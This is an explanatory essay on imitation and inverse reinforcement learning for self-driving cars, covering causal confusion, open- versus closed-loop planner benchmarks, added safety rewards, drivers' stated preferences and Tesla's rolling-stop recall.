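In one example from *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023), the paper's learned planner correctly predicted which lane a human driver would take. But once it controlled the car, it began extrapolating from its own small errors after half a second and eventually drove off the road.

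One remedy is to let the system drive, collect the situations it gets into, ask the expert what she would do there, and retrain. This procedure, called DAgger, works well if the expert is a program. With a human expert, recreating the dangerous situations may be impossible. Engineers can also push the expert off course while recording, so that the data include recoveries. The researchers did this in 10% of the data in the CARLA experiment above.

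*Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Popov, Degirmenci and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2024) used a *world model*, a network that predicts how the situation will change after each action. During training, the world model generates situations that are not in the recordings, and the driving policy learns to choose actions that lead back to situations like the expert's. This doesn't require anyone to write a reward function, although the expert here was itself a program trained by reinforcement learning with a reward its designers had chosen.

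The system learned from 50,000 clips of 1.2 seconds each, about 17 hours of driving. In a CARLA town and weather that it had not trained on, it got a driving score of 70 out of 100, compared with 88 for the expert. The researchers report that it completed 100% of the route and had an infraction score of 80. CARLA's driving score is normally route completion multiplied by the infraction score, which would give 80 here, so one of these figures may be a misprint. For comparison, the researchers list a score of 7.8 for a behavioural cloning system from 2019.

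The world model accounts for only part of that progress. When the researchers removed it and used behavioural cloning with otherwise the same design, the system scored worse but still drove well. They attribute its good driving mainly to a pretrained image network that older systems didn't have. An imitator can therefore drive much better with improved perception, without inferring what the expert wants.

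Inverse reinforcement learning has some built-in protection against compounding error. In maximum-causal-entropy IRL, the forward pass counts the situations that the model's own policy reaches. A policy that drifts out of its lane would have different feature totals from the expert's, and training would correct it. This works only if the engineer's transition probabilities or simulator correctly predict the drift.

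### Copying the effects of the expert's actions

A system can also predict the expert well by relying on a consequence of her actions instead of the reason for them. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network that sees both the road and the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on. This predicts the recordings very well, because the light is on for nearly all of every braking manoeuvre. When the network drives, it waits for the light before braking, but the light comes on only when it brakes. Covering the dashboard would make the network drive better, even though it would have less information.

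The same thing can happen without a light if the system's input includes what the driver did a moment earlier. Suppose she brakes for three seconds once a minute, and the log has ten samples a second. The rule "repeat the previous action" is wrong only when she starts or stops braking, so it correctly predicts 598 of the 600 samples in each minute, or 99.7%. A system that responds to the road but starts and stops braking 0.3 seconds late gets only 99% right. The copying rule predicts better, but a car that follows it will never start braking. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem and describes it as a widespread form of causal confusion.

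de Haan and colleagues tested the idea on two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. They trained pairs of identical networks on the same demonstrations. One network in each pair could see the previous action, which in the Atari games appeared as a small number on the screen. All the networks had almost no error on held-out demonstrations. But the networks that could see the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others or never did. In Pong, the network with this extra information predicted the expert more accurately and scored fewer points.

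Wang and colleagues (2019) trained two networks to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Both used overhead images, and one also received the car's recent positions.

| | With the car's past positions | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out recordings (perplexity) | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The network with more information predicted better and drove worse on every measure. de Haan and colleagues consider this strong evidence that causal confusion is common in realistic settings. The result is consistent with that explanation, but the experiment didn't test what the network relied on. The collision counts also varied a lot, with a reported spread of 5.7 for the first network and 2.6 for the second.

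If an engineer could switch the dashboard light on and off while the expert drove, he would soon see that it had no effect on her braking. The remedy uses the same principle. It trains a single network that can ignore any chosen subset of its inputs, which gives $2^n$ candidate policies for $n$ inputs, or about a billion for 30. It then searches for the subset that contains only the real causes of the expert's actions, either by asking the expert what she would do where the candidates disagree most or by letting candidates act and measuring how much reward they earn.

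In the two control tasks, running the candidates identified the right inputs after tens of attempts. In the Atari games, asking the expert didn't help. The researchers suggest that agreement with the expert is an imperfect substitute for the true reward. Running the candidates was the more successful remedy, but it requires a score for each attempt. Atari games provide a score, whereas for a car someone has to define good driving.

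A fitted reward function can contain a similar mistake. Braking and the dashboard light always occur together in the log, so if an engineer includes the light in the list of features, the fitted weights may imply that the driver brakes because she likes having the light on.

### Cars that stop and don't start again

*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) reports causal confusion in a more realistic setting. The expert was a program that drove around a simulated town in CARLA with access to the full map and the position of every car and pedestrian. By default, each network learned from ten hours of the expert's driving. Its input was a single camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command such as "turn left".

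In the test, a trip succeeded if the car reached its destination in time without a significant collision. Running a red light didn't count as a failure unless it led to a collision. The table gives the success rates of the best system.

| Traffic | Familiar town and weather | New town and weather |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 90% |
| Regular | 83% | 56% |
| Dense | 42% | 24% |

Other road users caused far more difficulty than unfamiliar streets. Some cars also stopped and never moved off again, which the researchers call the *inertia problem*. Suppose the expert waits at a red light for 30 seconds. At ten samples a second, the log contains 300 samples with a speed of zero, and she stays still in all but the last. The rule "stay still if your speed is zero" is right for 299 of them. The car's speed is zero because the expert decided earlier to stop, but the network uses it as a cue to remain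 stopped.

Codevilla and colleagues trained networks on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving. The more data they used, the larger the share of trips that failed because the car stood still. The networks trained on ten hours did best in most conditions. The extra hours contained many more waits at traffic lights but few new situations. All the training data came from a town with only 2.9 kilometres of road, so this result may not apply to a large fleet driving on many different roads.

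Training the network to also estimate the car's speed from the image reduced the problem. This makes the network more likely to detect things that affect speed, such as traffic lights and free space ahead. In the new town and weather, the success rate rose from 66% to 90% with no traffic and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, though some cars still failed to move off.

In one comparison, two networks had the same design and training data and differed only in their random seed. One hit other vehicles more often, while the other tended to stop when there was no danger and ran out of time. Someone who inferred values from their driving might conclude that the first was reckless and the second was timid, but both had imitated the same expert, and how cautious each became depended partly on its random seed.

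### Planners that predict well and drive badly

NuPlan, a benchmark based on 1,300 hours of recorded driving, allows a direct comparison of the two kinds of test because it gives each planner both an open-loop and a closed-loop score out of 100. The open-loop score measures how close the planner's predicted path over the next eight seconds is to the human's. The closed-loop score rewards progress, comfort, keeping to the speed limit and staying well clear of a collision, and usually falls to zero if the planner causes a crash. Planners receive exact information about the map and other road users, so the benchmark doesn't cover perception errors.

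Dauner and colleagues scored a range of planners on 1,118 scenarios of 15 seconds each. One was the *Intelligent Driver Model*, a rule for following traffic that is over twenty years old. It sets the car's acceleration to

$$a-a\,(v/v_0)^{\delta}-a\,(s^*/s)^{2},$$

where $a$ is the acceleration limit, $v$ the speed, $v_0$ the target speed, $s$ the gap to the car ahead and $s^*$ the safety margin. The car accelerates on an open road, eases off as it approaches the target speed, and brakes if the gap becomes smaller than the margin. An engineer chooses the parameters by hand.

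| Planner | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open (learned) | 86 | 54 |
| GC-PGP (learned) | 83 | 55 |
| Urban Driver (learned) | 82 | 50 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 64 | 72 |
| Intelligent Driver Model (rules) | 38 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 42 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid (rules and learning) | 84 | 92 |
| The human's recorded path | 100 | 80 |

The best predictor, PDM-Open, ignores all other road users and uses only the car's recent motion and the centre line of its route. Part of the difference between it and the Intelligent Driver Model comes from choices that don't matter much for safety. In one scenario, the rule-based planner takes a different lane from the human and drives without trouble, so it gets a low open-loop score and a high closed-loop one. Lowering the Intelligent Driver Model's acceleration limit $a$ from 1.0 to 0.1 metres per second squared was also enough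 to make it a better predictor and a worse driver. Its open-loop score rose from 38 to 48, and its closed-loop score fell from 77 to 54.

PDM-Hybrid is the clearest example of how little the open-loop score may depend on how a planner drives. It takes the path chosen by PDM-Closed and uses a neural network to adjust only the part more than two seconds ahead. The car's controller uses only the first two seconds of each path, so the two planners drive identically. Yet PDM-Hybrid's open-loop score is 84, twice PDM-Closed's 42.

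The organisers' paper, *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), also reports that learned planners do best in open-loop tests and rule-based planners in closed-loop ones. It explains that a planner's driving can lead to situations that were never in the training data. But it warns that the simulated traffic follows a rule much like the Intelligent Driver Model, which may give that planner an unfair advantage. Dauner and colleagues' results suggest that this advantage doesn't fully explain the difference. When the other cars simply repeat their recorded movements, the Intelligent Driver Model still beats the best learned planner, though only by 76 to 73. That version of the test is also flawed, because the other cars don't react to the planner at all.

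The closed-loop score is also a biased measure of good driving. PDM-Closed's score of 92, against 80 for the human's recorded path, doesn't show that it drives better than the human, because a recorded path can't respond when the simulated cars behave differently from the real ones. When the simulated cars repeat the real cars' recorded movements, the human's path scores 94 and PDM-Closed scores 93. PDM-Closed also selects its path with a formula that closely resembles the benchmark's scoring rules, so its designers already knew which trade-offs would score well.

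A system can also score well in open-loop tests while barely using its cameras. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) examines systems trained on nuScenes, a popular dataset in which the car drives roughly straight ahead 73.9% of the time. It compares two well-known camera-based systems, UniAD and VAD, with Ego-MLP, a small network that uses no camera images, only the car's speed, acceleration, heading and navigation command.

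| System | Average distance from the expert's path | Paths that hit a kerb |
|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead at the current speed | 0.83 m | 8.6% |
| Ego-MLP | 0.35 m | 2.9% |
| UniAD | 0.46 m | 1.6% |
| VAD | 0.37 m | 2.5% |
| VAD with blank camera images | 0.46 m | 3.7% |
| VAD with its speed reading halved | 3.19 m | 2.8% |

Of the six systems, the network without cameras stays closest to the expert's path. VAD's average distance from that path grows by only 9 centimetres when its camera images are blank, but by almost three metres when its speed reading is halved. Li and colleagues introduced the kerb measure to reveal differences that the distance measure misses. This measure also has a weakness, because a car that hardly moves will rarely hit a kerb. When the researchers set VAD's speed reading to zero, only 1.2% of its paths hit a kerb.

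None of these systems drove during the tests, so the results don't show how often each would crash. Speed is also a legitimate input, because a careful driver considers her current speed. But if a blind system does as well as a sighted one on a test, that test can't show that the sighted system has learned why the expert slows down.

Driving tests on real roads are expensive and potentially dangerous, so researchers are still looking for a better test that uses recorded driving. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (October 2025) called it unclear whether current tests on recordings adequately reflect performance on the road, and proposed another measure.

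### Adding a written reward to imitation

Developers can make an imitator safer by specifying what it should avoid. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) of the self-driving company Waymo found that 30 million examples of expert driving were not enough for behavioural cloning to handle complex situations. They altered some recorded trajectories to create collisions and departures from the road, and trained the system with penalties for these events and an incentive to make progress. The resulting system was robust enough to drive a real car.

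Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, also at Waymo, combined imitation with reinforcement learning. Their policy $\pi$ maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^tR(s_t,a_t)\Big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{recordings}}\big[\log\pi(a\mid s)\big].$$

The second term is predictive fit, weighted by $\lambda$. The policy learns from both terms in situations the recordings cover, and mainly from the reward elsewhere.

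The researchers wrote the reward themselves. It has one part for collisions and one for leaving the road:

$$R_{\text{collision}}=\min(d_{\text{car}}-1,\,0),\qquad R_{\text{off-road}}=\text{clip}(-1-d_{\text{edge}},\,-2,\,0).$$

Here $d_{\text{car}}$ is the distance in metres to the nearest vehicle, and $d_{\text{edge}}$ is the distance past the edge of the road, which is negative while the car is on the road. The clip keeps the off-road penalty between 0 and 2 points. A car 0.4 metres from another vehicle loses 0.6 points per step, and a car 0.5 metres inside the edge of the road loses 0.5.

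The trade-offs in these formulas didn't come from any driver. Touching another vehicle loses 1 point per step at any speed, while being a metre or more off the road loses 2. For events of equal length, the reward alone would therefore favour clipping another car over swerving onto the verge. Abbeel and Ng's "nice" driver had the opposite priority. The researchers intended the reward only as a simple safety constraint and relied on imitation for everything else. The recordings may therefore outweigh this preference in familiar situations, but the policy has little to imitate in an unusual emergency.

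The training data came from over 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. Lu and colleagues cut it into ten-second segments and ranked each by how likely another planner was to crash or nearly crash in it. In the most difficult segments, the combined method had over 38% fewer failures than imitation alone. Imitation did well in the easy segments, which resemble most of the recordings. Reinforcement learning alone was less safe than the combination and produced more swerving and abrupt acceleration, because the reward did not include comfort.

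The test counts collisions and leaving the road as failures, and the added reward penalises the same two things. The improvement therefore shows that the reward worked as intended, but not that the policy balances these risks against each other, or against delay, as a good driver would. The other road users also repeated their recorded movements, so none of them braked to make room for the car.

Engineers might use human ratings of trajectories to set the trade-offs in an added reward, but someone still has to decide what the raters should compare. Even a sensible addition can cause harm if it leaves something out. UniAD has an optional step that moves its predicted path away from obstacles. Li and colleagues found that this step reduced the share of predicted paths with a collision from 0.62% to 0.51%, but increased the share that hit a kerb from 1.7% to 7.8%. The recorded drivers presumably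 cared about avoiding both, but the correction's formula included only obstacles.

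## Comparing recorded driving with stated preferences and traffic law

Researchers can also ask people how they want a car to drive, or check what traffic law requires. If a driver's answers conflict with her recorded driving, at least one of them is a poor guide to what she wants. The conflict doesn't show which, because her answers also depend on what the researcher asks and which alternatives he offers. Traffic law may not match anyone's preferences exactly, because it is a compromise between many people's interests and is written so that police and courts can apply it.

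### Do people want a car that drives as they do?

Engineers who fit a reward function to a customer's driving often assume that the customer wants an automated car to drive the same way. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested this assumption with 15 students in a driving simulator. Each student first drove a 9.6-mile course. At a later session, the student rode as a passenger while the simulated car drove parts of the course in four styles: the student's own, another participant's, an aggressive one and a defensive one.

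The researchers didn't tell participants that one of the styles was their own. They also changed the scenery and smoothed out steering wobbles that might have given it away. The test consisted of two lane-changing tasks on an expressway and two turns in town. After each task, participants rated every style for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving.

Nine of the 15 participants preferred a style other than their own on at least one task. Overall, the preferred styles were significantly more defensive than the participants' own, with larger gaps and slower turns. On each task, 80–93% of participants preferred the style they thought was closest to their own, but 46–67% were wrong about which style was closest. This was only somewhat better than guessing among the four styles, which would be wrong 75% of the time. One participant, riding with a copy of their own driving,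 complained that the car "gave a lot of room, more than I would have probably".

The evidence that people want a more defensive car is weaker than the evidence that they misjudge their own style. The difference in defensiveness was significant on only two of the four tasks, and on one of the others people on average preferred a more aggressive style. The overall test also appears to treat about 60 ratings from 15 people as independent, which probably makes the result look more certain than it is. Because participants chose among a few fixed styles, the study can't show which style they would have liked best.

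If the finding is right, it has at least two explanations. A driver may accept a short gap because she controls the brake, and want a longer one when she doesn't. Basu and colleagues cite earlier research in which people preferred lower speeds when they weren't in control. In that case, recordings of her driving would be good evidence of what she wants as a driver but not as a passenger. Or she may want the longer gap in both roles but fail to keep it when she drives. The study doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

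Later studies mostly agree that copying the driver isn't enough. In another simulator study, *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), some people preferred their own style, but most preferred a more passive one that adapted to traffic. *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles* found that people preferred automated driving that was slower and smoother than their own and kept larger gaps. In *Should my vehicle drive as I do?*, 35 people judged their own style against four typical ones. Many liked their own, though not in every situation, and the great majority liked certain typical styles.

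In contrast, the similarly titled *Should my automated car drive as I do?* reports that studies agree on the benefits of imitating the driver's own style. Both views could be right. For example, someone might like a defensive style best, her own second and a standard factory setting least. She would choose her own style in a study that offered only that and the factory setting, but would choose the defensive style if the study included it.

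People may also answer a different question from the one the researcher meant to ask. In *The effect of varying levels of vehicle automation*, drivers preferred a system that changed lanes quite differently from how they did. The researchers thought this showed that people would rather not have to intervene, so the preference may have had little to do with the car's path. Preferences could also change with experience. A passenger who doesn't yet trust the car may ask for a gap of 50 metres but be happy with 30 a year later. An engineer who treated the passenger's first answer as one of her values would have designed the car around her initial distrust.

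*MAVERIC* (2023) proposes a practical compromise in which the car learns the user's own driving style and can then drive more or less aggressively than she does. The recordings supply a starting point, but deciding how far to move from it still requires asking the user or predicting her answer.

### Ratings of possible paths

People can also judge how a car should have driven in a particular situation. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, released 4,021 twenty-second recordings from Waymo's cars, chosen because they show rare and difficult events such as a falling scooter or a flock of birds on the road. Trained raters judged possible paths in these situations as follows:

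1. A rater watches the recording and marks the moment when the car has to make an important decision.
2. A computer model generates up to 64 paths for the next five seconds, and software narrows them down to a varied set, usually of fewer than 12.
3. The rater picks three, including at least one good one.
4. Each path starts with 10 points. The rater deducts 2 points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 point for unnecessary braking or inefficiency.

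Raters add up the deductions and can take off more when a path has several faults. Under the standard deductions, a path that passes dangerously close to a cyclist but is otherwise perfect scores 8, while a safe path that reacts late, brakes needlessly and makes slow progress scores 6. Few people would rank the dangerous path higher. Waymo's instructions partly determine the trade-off between safety and delay, so the scores don't directly measure what the raters value.

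The raters can also see what the other road users did next. This helps them notice a collision, but the driver had to decide without that information. If she slowed for a child who then stayed on the pavement, a rater might mark the braking as unnecessary even though it was sensible at the time.

To score a driving system, the researchers compare its path with the three rated ones. If a rated path has $s$ points, a path near it receives

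$$s\times0.1^{\max(e-1,\,0)},$$

where $e$ is the larger of the sideways and lengthwise distances between the paths, each divided by an allowance. At 11 metres per second or more, the allowances after three seconds are 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthwise. A system that ends up 4 metres short of a path rated 10 therefore gets the full 10 points, and one that ends up 5 metres short gets 5.6. The system keeps its best score from the three comparisons. The researchers average the results at three and five seconds and raise anything below 4 to 4.

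A path far from all three rated paths gets 4 points whether it is harmless or disastrous, because nobody has rated anything like it. In one of the paper's examples, the rated paths either stay in the lane or change lanes, and a system that drives fast between the two gets the minimum score.

For 19 submitted systems, Xu and colleagues compared these scores with each system's average distance from the path the car actually drove. Systems that stayed closer to the driven path tended to score better with the raters, but only mildly. WayNet was among the closest to the driven path but scored well below most others, while HMVLM was further away than many and scored near the top. Some recordings come from cars that were driving themselves, so the driven path isn't always a human's.

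A weak correlation makes sense where several paths are reasonable. In the nuPlan tests, for example, the rule-based planner took a different lane from the human and drove without trouble. But the rater score is itself an open-loop measure, so it can't replace a test in which the planner drives.

Developers can also use the ratings for training. Two of the systems, Poutine and AutoVLA, used reinforcement learning. Poutine's reward was the rater score, while AutoVLA's was based on distance from the path actually driven. Poutine improved much more, which Xu and colleagues attribute mainly to the reward. Because the rater score was also the test metric, this result shows that a system can learn to score well on the formula. Whether Poutine also learned to drive more as people want depends on how well the formula represents their preferences.

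### What comparisons and corrections add

An analyst working from recorded driving has to guess which alternatives the driver considered. If he asks her to compare options instead, he chooses the alternatives himself and can include situations she has never met on the road.

Stated preferences can resolve the ambiguity in the overtaking example. When the log contained only encounters with a 4-second delay, in which the driver stayed behind 80% of the time, all the weights along a line fitted equally well. The analyst could ask her whether she would stay or overtake in similar encounters with a 16-second delay. If she answers the way she drives, she chooses to stay 20% of the time. This gives him a second equation, and he correctly infers that she weighs the risk of overtaking the same as a 10-second delay.

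The analyst still needs a behavioural model to interpret the driver's answers, usually the *Bradley–Terry model*, which is softmax choice between two options. She has more time to think at a desk than behind a slow car, so she may choose more consistently. If her answers contain half as much noise as her driving, she will choose to stay only 6% of the time when the delay is 16 seconds. If he assumes equal noise, he will infer that the risk is worth 8 seconds instead of 10. He could avoid this error by asking about two different delays and using only her answers, because the change in noise would then rescale both weights equally. But if she judges risk differently when answering questions than when driving, using only her answers will also mislead him.

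The analyst can also ask narrower questions. In a robot-arm study, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues showed people two situations and asked in which one the robot better respected a single feature, such as its distance from a laptop while carrying a full or an empty mug. People could also answer that the two were equivalent, which indicated that the change in circumstances didn't matter. Driving data alone couldn't show whether the near gap bothered the driver more in the rain, but the analyst could show her the same gap on a wet and a dry road and ask which is worse. The method assumes that people can judge one feature at a time without being influenced by which situation they prefer overall.

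Comparisons of short clips have a further difficulty, which is that the analyst may mistake a means for an end, as with Alice's vegetables.

A *correction* changes what the car is doing, as when a passenger asks for a larger gap. In an *intervention*, the driver takes over the wheel or the brake. Both show that the person preferred something other than what the car was doing, and both happen in situations that the car's own driving has produced. Ordinary recordings of an expert contain few of these situations.

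Interpreting passengers' interventions requires assumptions about when people bother to act. Suppose an automated car follows a van at 20 metres and its passenger would prefer 30. The shorter gap loses her 1 point, but the effort of taking over would lose her 2, so she does nothing. An analyst who treats her inaction as approval will conclude that 20 metres suits her as well as 30, while one who allows for the effort can conclude only that the shorter gap loses her less than 2 points.

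When she does brake, she may dislike the gap, or she may doubt that the car has noticed the van. If she doubts the car, a display showing that it had detected the van might have stopped her from braking, even with the same gap. Her interventions therefore depend on her beliefs as well as her preferences, just as her own driving does, but the relevant beliefs now include those about the car.

### Rolling stops

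Many drivers slow down at a stop sign without stopping completely. This behavior has several plausible explanations, and an automated car should respond to them differently.

| Why she rolls through | Evidence that would support it | What it implies for an automated car |
|---|---|---|
| She cares little about the rule | She rolls through even with time to spare, and defends it when asked | Roll, if the car serves only her preferences |
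| She believes the road is clear | She halts when a hedge blocks her view | Roll only if the car can tell as reliably that the road is clear |
| Habit | She rolls through even after deciding to stop properly | Stop, if she wishes she had |
| Haste | She halts when she isn't late | Stop on ordinary trips |
| She thinks she has halted | Asked straight afterwards, she reports a full stop | Stop, because she was trying to |

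Suppose she rolls through 90% of the time at junctions where she can see that nobody is coming, and a full stop would take 3 seconds longer. At the weight on time from the overtaking example, 0.231 points per second, the time saved is worth 0.69 points. If she cared only about time, the softmax model would predict that she rolls through 67% of the time. To match the observed 90%, an analyst who adds a weight for breaking the rule would have to conclude that she gains another 1.5 points from breaking it.

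The driver probably doesn't enjoy breaking the law that much. If she was in a hurry on these trips and each second mattered three times as much as usual, the model would predict 89% even if she got no enjoyment from breaking the rule. Habit could produce the same figure. Her recorded speed at the sign fits all of these explanations. Knowing when she was due to arrive would help test whether she was in a hurry, but we would probably have to ask her to distinguish habit from indifference to the rule. As with the smoker who would go on smoking, a reward function that predicts the behaviour everywhere might still misrepresent what she wants.

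Tesla's 2022 recall for rolling stops looks like a case of a car that learned a bad habit from human drivers, but it wasn't. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla submitted to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, describes a function that Tesla had designed. A software update in October 2020 introduced it as part of the company's Full Self-Driving (Beta) system. The car could pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 miles per hour if it met seven conditions:

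- The user had enabled the function.
- The junction was an all-way stop.
- The car was already travelling below 5.6 miles per hour.
- It detected no relevant moving cars nearby.
- It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists nearby.
- Visibility was sufficient.
- Every road entering the junction had a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less.

If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop. The recall is therefore evidence about a rule that engineers wrote, not about whether IRL works. It covered 53,822 vehicles, and Tesla disabled the function with a software update. Tesla reported that it knew of no collisions or injuries related to the function, but acknowledged in the filing that entering an all-way stop without stopping may increase the risk of a collision.

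The conditions assume the second explanation in the table, that a rolling stop is acceptable when the road is clear. Elon Musk defended the function on the same grounds, writing that there were "no safety issues" because the car slowed to about 2 miles per hour and continued only if the view was clear and there were no cars or pedestrians (Insurance Journal, 2022). According to The Drive, most US states require a full stop, though federal law doesn't govern the matter. Requiring a full stop even when the road looks clear has an advantage, because it may look clear only because the driver or camera has missed a cyclist.

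A year later, Tesla recalled 362,758 vehicles with the same system. Fortune (2023) lists failing to come to a complete stop among the regulator's examples of unsafe behaviour. The example alone doesn't show whether a written rule or a trained network caused the failure.

Tesla's later software is a better example of learned rolling stops. *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) describes a live-streamed drive in which the car slowed at a stop sign but crossed the line without stopping. Musk said this version had no code for stopping at stop signs and had learned from videos of human driving. Ashok Elluswamy, who led the software team, cited Tesla's data and said that only 0.5% of people actually stop. Musk added that Tesla had trained the system to obey the sign because regulators insisted.

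On this description, the system imitated drivers without inferring a reward function, so it isn't an example of IRL either. The 0.5% figure is a spoken claim from the company and would depend on what counts as stopping and how often other traffic was present. If it is right, a perfect imitator would roll through 199 of every 200 stop signs, and perfectly lawful driving would be a very poor prediction of what people do there. Tesla's extra training made the car follow the law more closely, but we can't tell from that whether the recorded drivers would have approved.

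### Whose values the reward should represent

If the driver in the last example rolls through a stop sign, she saves 3 seconds and a pedestrian bears part of the risk. Her driving can at best reveal how much weight she gives to that risk. The pedestrian might give it far more weight, but a record of pedals and steering doesn't include pedestrians' preferences, and recording a million drivers would only improve the estimate of what drivers want.

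*Social Cohesion in Autonomous Driving* (2018) suggests that if all the human drivers nearby consistently behave in a certain way, an automated car probably should too. This can be sensible when every car ahead swerves, because the drivers may have seen something the automated car's sensors missed. The argument is weaker at a stop sign, where the other drivers may be acting on a shared habit rather than useful information.

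Tesla makes a related case to European regulators in *Article 39*, a collection of evidence supporting an application for approval. The document describes a neural network that imitates "high quality and safe driving from humans". Someone has to decide which human driving is good enough to imitate, so choosing the recordings already involves a value judgement. Tesla also asks for permission to exceed the detected speed limit in certain cases to suit the surrounding traffic.

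To support this request, Tesla examined 708 European driving samples in which the car exceeded the detected limit. In 98% of the high-speed cases, the car drove no faster than the median speed of the traffic around it. This suggests that the car keeps pace with other drivers, but it doesn't show that their speed is right. People who live beside the road might prefer that drivers keep to the limit.

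A car could rule out paths that violate safety requirements or the law, then use the passenger's preferences to choose among the rest. Basu and colleagues take roughly this view of driving style, treating it as a choice among many safe paths. A passenger could then ask for gentle braking or a larger gap, but not for a rolling stop. But fixed limits sometimes need exceptions. Xu and colleagues point out that a car may reasonably move partly off the road to avoid an emergency, although common scoring rules penalise this heavily. Someone has to decide when such an exception is justified, and it affects people other than the passenger.
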